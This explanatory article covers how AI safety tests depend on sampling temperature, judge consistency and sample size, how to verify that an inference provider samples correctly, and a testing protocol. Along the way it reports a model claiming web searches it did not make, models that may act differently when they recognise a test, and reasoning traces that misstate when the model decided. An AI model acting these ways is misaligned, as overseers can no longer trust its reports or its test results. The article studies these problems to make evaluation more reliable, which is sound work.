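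If the provider's token has the highest total, its score is zero. Otherwise, its score is the highest total minus its own. In the Gumbel example from the first section, the totals were 2.16, 2.60 and −0.19, so the second token should be chosen. Returning the first token would score 0.44 and returning the third would score 2.79. Rounding usually causes only small gaps, so a large one is suspicious. The verifier caps extreme scores, averages them over many tokens and compares the result with runs known to be correct.

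The tests of Token-DiFR used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million tokens per set-up. Accuracy is given as the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of correct and faulty set-ups. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. For the two 8B models, it generally needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect large faults, such as a wrong seed. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler fault, in which the model's record of earlier tokens was stored in 8 bits.

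Hardware differences make small faults harder to detect. When the correct runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B came from two types of processor, the average score couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It also missed a simulated bug that chose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. Cross-entropy detected both, and so did versions of Token-DiFR that gave more weight to rare large gaps. Computing several scores from the same replies is therefore worthwhile.

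The verifier also has to decide which differences are acceptable. Running Qwen3-30B-A3B in another software library produced gaps about as large as the 8-bit storage did. Karvonen and colleagues left that library out of their main baseline. Including it would have made real faults harder to find, but leaving it out means an honest provider who uses it might fail the test.

If a provider doesn't offer a seed, the verifier can replay outputs generated at temperature 0. This checks the model's scores but not temperature, truncation or random draws, because greedy decoding uses none of them. A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations and can detect 4-bit quantization from just two tokens. It needs the provider's cooperation, and it can't check the sampler either, because a provider could compute valid records for text generated elsewhere.

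When a replay fails, the pattern of the gaps helps to locate the fault:

- **Large gaps wherever several tokens are plausible.** The server probably used another seed, another sampling method or a watermark that supplies its own noise.
- **Tokens that the verifier's truncation rule excludes.** The server's top-p or top-k setting is probably looser than the stated one.
- **Many small gaps.** Quantization or different hardware is the likely cause, and a test on the provider's type of processor can help separate them.
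- **Rare but very large gaps.** These suggest an intermittent bug in the sampler, so the affected requests are worth checking for a shared server, time or software version.

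## Testing safety under the sampling settings used in deployment

Safety testers often run a model under different sampling settings from those its users get. The test results then describe real use only if the tested behaviour is about as common under both settings. Averages over many prompts are often similar under both, but results for single prompts and for rare behaviour may differ.

Suppose a model's reply to a risky request depends entirely on its first token, which begins either a refusal or a harmful answer. Temperature changes the chance of the harmful answer as follows:

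| Chance at T = 1 | Chance at T = 0.5 | At T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | Never |
| 40% | 31% | Never |
| 60% | 69% | Always |

A greedy test (T = 0) can therefore understate or overstate the rate of harmful answers. If a test has 100 prompts, 90 with a 1% chance of a harmful answer and ten with a 40% chance, the model gives harmful answers 4.9% of the time at T = 1 and never at T = 0. If those ten prompts have a 60% chance instead, the rates are 6.9% at T = 1 and 10% at T = 0.

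Truncation can also hide the behaviour, since a test at T = 1 with top-p 0.95 would never produce the 1% answer. Real refusals rarely depend on one token, so only experiments can show how large these effects are.

### Refusals at different temperatures

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The requests came from two public test sets and used no tricks to get around the models' safety training. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses across the four models. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged whether each response refused, partly complied or fully complied.

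The table gives the share of requests for which the label changed at least once:

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The last column is higher partly because 20 responses give a label more chances to change than five do. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time and complies otherwise, its label changes within five responses 41% of the time and within 20 responses 88% of the time. Such figures are comparable only between tests with the same number of responses.

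Larsen also measured stability, the share of responses to a request that have the most common label for that request. Average stability fell from 0.977 at T = 0 to 0.942 at T = 1. The effect of temperature is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Kendall's W was only 0.038, on a scale from 0 (no common order across requests when temperatures are ranked by stability) to 1 (the same order for every request).

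Much of the instability came from requests whose harmfulness is debatable. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of the 112 copyright-related requests, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so these categories are rough.

Less stable behaviour wasn't more harmful on average. Full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%, so a test with greedy decoding would have overstated the rate at that temperature. Larsen suggests that high-temperature responses may be less coherent and so less likely to help with the request, in which case the lower rate would not mean the model was more cautious.

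Larsen recommends one response per request for tests at T = 0. For Llama, a single response at T = 0 matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at T = 1. But the 98.7% figure shows only that responses at T = 0 are consistent with each other. A model with a 40% chance of a harmful answer at T = 1 could refuse in all five runs at T = 0, and the test would look perfectly reliable while missing the harmful answers that users see at T = 1.

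### Changes that come from the judge

Labels changed even at a temperature of 0, because rounding on the server can change the text and a judge can give different labels to identical text. Larsen's judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0.

To separate the two causes, Larsen looked at requests where all five greedy responses were identical, which made up 73% of requests for Llama but only 18% for Qwen 2.5. The judge still labeled identical responses differently on 1 of 643 such requests for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 label changes at T = 0 therefore came from the judge alone. If the judge was equally inconsistent on Qwen's other requests, it would account for about 50 of the 81, although those requests may be easier or harder to judge.

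The share of requests whose label changes also depends on the judge and the labels used. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with the first on 89% of responses from the two models that both judges assessed. When only the responses they agreed on were counted, the share fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Across all four models, counting partial compliance as refusal cut the average share from 24.9% to 11.4%, so fewer than half of the unstable requests ever switched between full compliance and a safer response.

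Judge errors distort the measured rate most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 responses, and the judge wrongly flags one safe response in 200. A test with 3,000 responses would produce about 3 harmful answers and 15 false alarms, so the measured rate would be six times the true rate. Running the judge at T = 0 makes its labels more repeatable but doesn't make them correct. People need to read the flagged responses, and a random sample of the others to look for missed cases.

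### Checking a greedy result about chains of thought

Developers also read chains of thought to look for signs of unsafe behaviour, so it matters whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine models and seven benchmarks in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. At each reasoning step, they used the model's internal state to estimate whether the model had already settled on the correct answer, and checked whether the text had stated it.

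The two measures agreed on 62% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the internal signal barely changed while the model kept writing what looked like further reasoning. Someone reading the chain could therefore misjudge when the model reached its decision.

The main experiments all used greedy decoding. To see whether the result depended on this, Li and colleagues tested two combinations of model and benchmark at T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95, using 60 problems and three responses per problem:

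| Model and task | Greedy accuracy | Accuracy at T = 0.6 | Problems where all three answers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 66.7% | 60.0% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 7B, planning | 95.0% | 97.2% | 93% |

The paper concludes that greedy decoding didn't cause the pattern. The check supports this only weakly, because it measured accuracy, length and agreement between answers but did not repeat the comparison between the internal state and the text. A model can give the same answer three times whether or not its written reasoning keeps pace with its decision. The finding may well hold at T = 0.6, but confirming it would require calculating the original score on the sampled chains.

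### How many responses a rare behaviour needs

The pass@k formula also gives the chance of seeing an unwanted behaviour at least once in a set of independent responses.

| Rate | Chance of seeing it in 100 responses | Responses needed for a 95% chance | Expected cases in a million responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | About 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | About 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | About 30,000 | 100 |
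| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | About 300,000 | 10 |

A hundred safe responses are therefore weak evidence that a behaviour never happens. They are compatible with any rate up to about 3%.

Measuring how often a behaviour occurs takes more responses than observing it once. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 100,000, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) suggests about a million samples. That would produce about ten cases, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 18 cases per million. Comparing two settings is harder still. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 at one temperature from 2 in 1,000 at another takes about 23,500 responses at each temperature.

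#### Rates and numbers of tries

Some striking differences between greedy decoding and sampling mostly reflect how many responses were generated. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful queries. They generated one greedy response per query and then 10,000 responses at T = 1.

| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy response | Queries with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
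|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures don't show that a single response is more likely to be harmful at T = 1. A query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful response has a 63% chance of counting in the last column, so a model with that low a rate on every query could still look far worse there than under greedy decoding. The index that Joshi and colleagues propose for risk hidden by greedy tests also combines the effects of temperature and the number of tries.

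The results do show that a harmless greedy response can't reliably show what a service will produce over millions of requests. The number of tries can also change which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to fewer queries than Qwen2.5 7B when each query was tried only a few times, but to more when each was tried 1,000 times. Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording could change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude, so even thousands of responses to one wording aren't enough to establish how the model handles the same request in other wordings.

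#### Rare prompts and rare draws

A behaviour can be rare because few prompts cause it, or because a given prompt causes it only occasionally. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that few prompts cause. They looked for extremely long or repetitive responses from ten open models, and for long responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

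Eshra and colleagues reach rare cases in stages. For example, they could keep the 10% of prompts that produce the longest responses, generate variations that meet the same length cutoff, and then keep the top 10% of those. After four stages, they reach responses with a probability of about 1 in 10,000 under the original set of prompts. They needed as few as 200 responses to estimate a probability this way. But the prompts come from a mathematical procedure, not real users, so they warn that the results don't estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

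They used greedy decoding so that only the prompt would vary. But greedy decoding makes some models much more likely to loop, as the AIME experiments showed, so the repetition estimates may be too high for a service that samples. GPT-5.4's responses may also still have varied between runs, because the GPT-5 family seems to lack a working temperature control.

#### Forecasting from a smaller test

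In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to show up in a small test. They estimated the probability that each query would produce an unwanted output, then examined how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries. Their method assumes that −ln(−ln p), where p is the highest probability, rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries.

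Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in a million chance of a bad response, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. With ten times as many queries, the logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third. If each further tenfold increase has the same effect, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

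In tests that used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast misuse across up to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The forecast relies on a line fitted to only the ten riskiest queries in the test, so an unlucky selection can make it inaccurate. It also applies only to the sampling settings used to measure the probabilities. If the service uses a different temperature, each query's probability changes and the line has to be fitted again.

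### Testing under real conditions

In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last response, and had the new model write a replacement. A grader then measured how often the new responses showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates after release.

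The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite responses in its own real conversations. The model and the type of conversation were the same as in production, so any remaining difference had to come from the test environment. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the test and production sampling pipelines, which they have since fixed. They don't say that temperature was the difference, so this is evidence for testing with the production system, not for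 using any particular temperature.

The choice of prompts can affect test results as much as the sampling settings. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of responses from traditional evaluations as tests, but labelled only 5.4% of real conversations that way. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, matching the deployed temperature won't make the results reflect real use. Even a realistic simulation can miss rare failures if it is too small. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

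#### What to look for in a system card

Developers often publish safety results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. The most useful details to check for each result are the temperature, truncation, reasoning mode, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and number of responses per prompt. Without them, readers can't rule out that a difference between two cards' results comes from the settings.

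For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Individual test results behind such a comparison are easier to interpret if both models ran under the same conditions, or if each ran under the conditions its users would encounter. A developer can also report more than one condition. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* does this for political even-handedness, with results from the API without added instructions and from claude.ai with a system prompt.

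Official guidance supports this kind of disclosure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators record and justify temperature, top-p and top-k, name the provider that served the model, and run several trials per question. The guidance mainly covers tests of ability and explicitly excludes tests of refusal and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. But these details matter at least as much in the excluded tests, because the sampler directly affects how often a behaviour appears.

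### Error bars for repeated responses

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply standard statistics to model evaluations. In safety tests with repeated responses, the main difficulty is that ten responses to one prompt provide less information about other prompts than one response to each of ten prompts.

Suppose a test uses N prompts with K responses each. Let B be the variance of the harmful-response rate between prompts, and W the average variance between responses to the same prompt. If the prompts are a random sample of the requests of interest, the standard error of the overall rate is:

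√((B + W/K) / N)

In the opening example, with 90% of prompts at a 1% chance and 10% at a 40% chance, B is 0.014 and W is 0.033. The result depends on whether the tester wants to know about these exact prompts or about similar ones:

| Test | Standard error for these prompts | Standard error for similar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, one response each | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 prompts, ten responses each | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |
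| 1,000 prompts, one response each | 0.6 points | 0.7 points |

Treating the ten responses per prompt as 1,000 independent results would give a standard error of 0.7 points for similar prompts, about half the correct figure. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, reports that the correct error can be more than three times the usual one. If all ten responses to a prompt always agreed, the correct error here would be √10, or about 3.2, times the one that assumes independence.

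NIST's *New Report*, a summary of 2026 guidance from the US standards agency, also distinguishes between a fixed set of questions and the wider population they represent. It notes that two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not in the wider population.

Lowering the temperature reduces variation between responses but also changes the rate being measured. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that averaging several responses reduces the noise while keeping the same expected score. To get steadier numbers from a safety test, averaging responses at the deployed temperature is therefore better than using T = 0.

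Wang also shows the benefit of using the same questions for both sides of a comparison. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the tester treats their scores as unrelated and uses one answer per problem. If the tester instead compares the scores problem by problem and averages several answers to each, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

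The usual formula for a 95% interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when a test finds few harmful answers. If none of 100 responses is harmful, it gives exactly 0%, with no uncertainty. If 2 of 1,000 independent responses are harmful, it gives a range from −0.1% to 0.5%. The Wilson interval, which Larsen uses for some results, gives 0.05% to 0.7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. For rare behaviour, the number of harmful answers matters too, because even thousands of responses may contain only two or three.

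### Which conclusions survive a change of temperature

Most safety results probably don't depend much on temperature. In Larsen's study, 72% to 82% of requests kept the same label in all 20 responses, and temperature had only a small effect on this stability. Large differences between models probably persist across temperatures too. Qwen 3 refused 92.5% of requests and Gemma 78.5%, a gap that a few borderline requests are unlikely to reverse.

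This evidence applies to average behaviour on direct requests, in models of up to 12 billion parameters and at temperatures up to 1. It gives much less support to claims about a single prompt, because a quarter of prompts can change label while the average stays almost the same. It gives almost no support to the claim that a model never does something, because a test of twenty responses has an 82% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses.

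A greedy test is reasonable for a quick comparison or for catching large changes between versions of a model, but it is a poor basis for stating how often users will see a failure. Testing whether a failure is rare enough to accept requires the deployed sampler and enough responses to estimate the failure rate reliably.

### A protocol for safety tests

1. Write down the settings that users will get, including temperature, truncation, system prompt, tools, reasoning mode and token limit. If the temperature is locked, test through the same interface that users have and record the date and model version.
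2. Run the main test with those settings. To estimate an average rate, many different prompts with one response each are better than a few prompts with many responses. Each response needs its own recorded seed if the system accepts one.
3. Repeat the test with the same prompts at T = 0 and at the highest temperature that users can choose, changing nothing else.
4. Draw 20 or more responses for borderline prompts. Where a single failure would be serious, use the table of rare behaviours to choose the number. Three thousand safe responses support a claim that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000 for that prompt, but not that it is zero.
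5. Have the judge label 200 saved responses five times each to measure its inconsistency. People should then check every flagged response and a random sample of the rest.
6. Report the rate at each setting with an interval, and give the numbers of prompts, responses and harmful cases. Keep the rate per response separate from the share of prompts with at least one failure, and state the number of tries behind the second figure.
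7. Retest after a change to the model, system prompt, sampler, number format or provider. If the usual rate is 5%, reliably detecting a rise to 10% takes about 430 independent responses before the change and 430 after it. Regular checks are worthwhile even without an announced change, because Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next.
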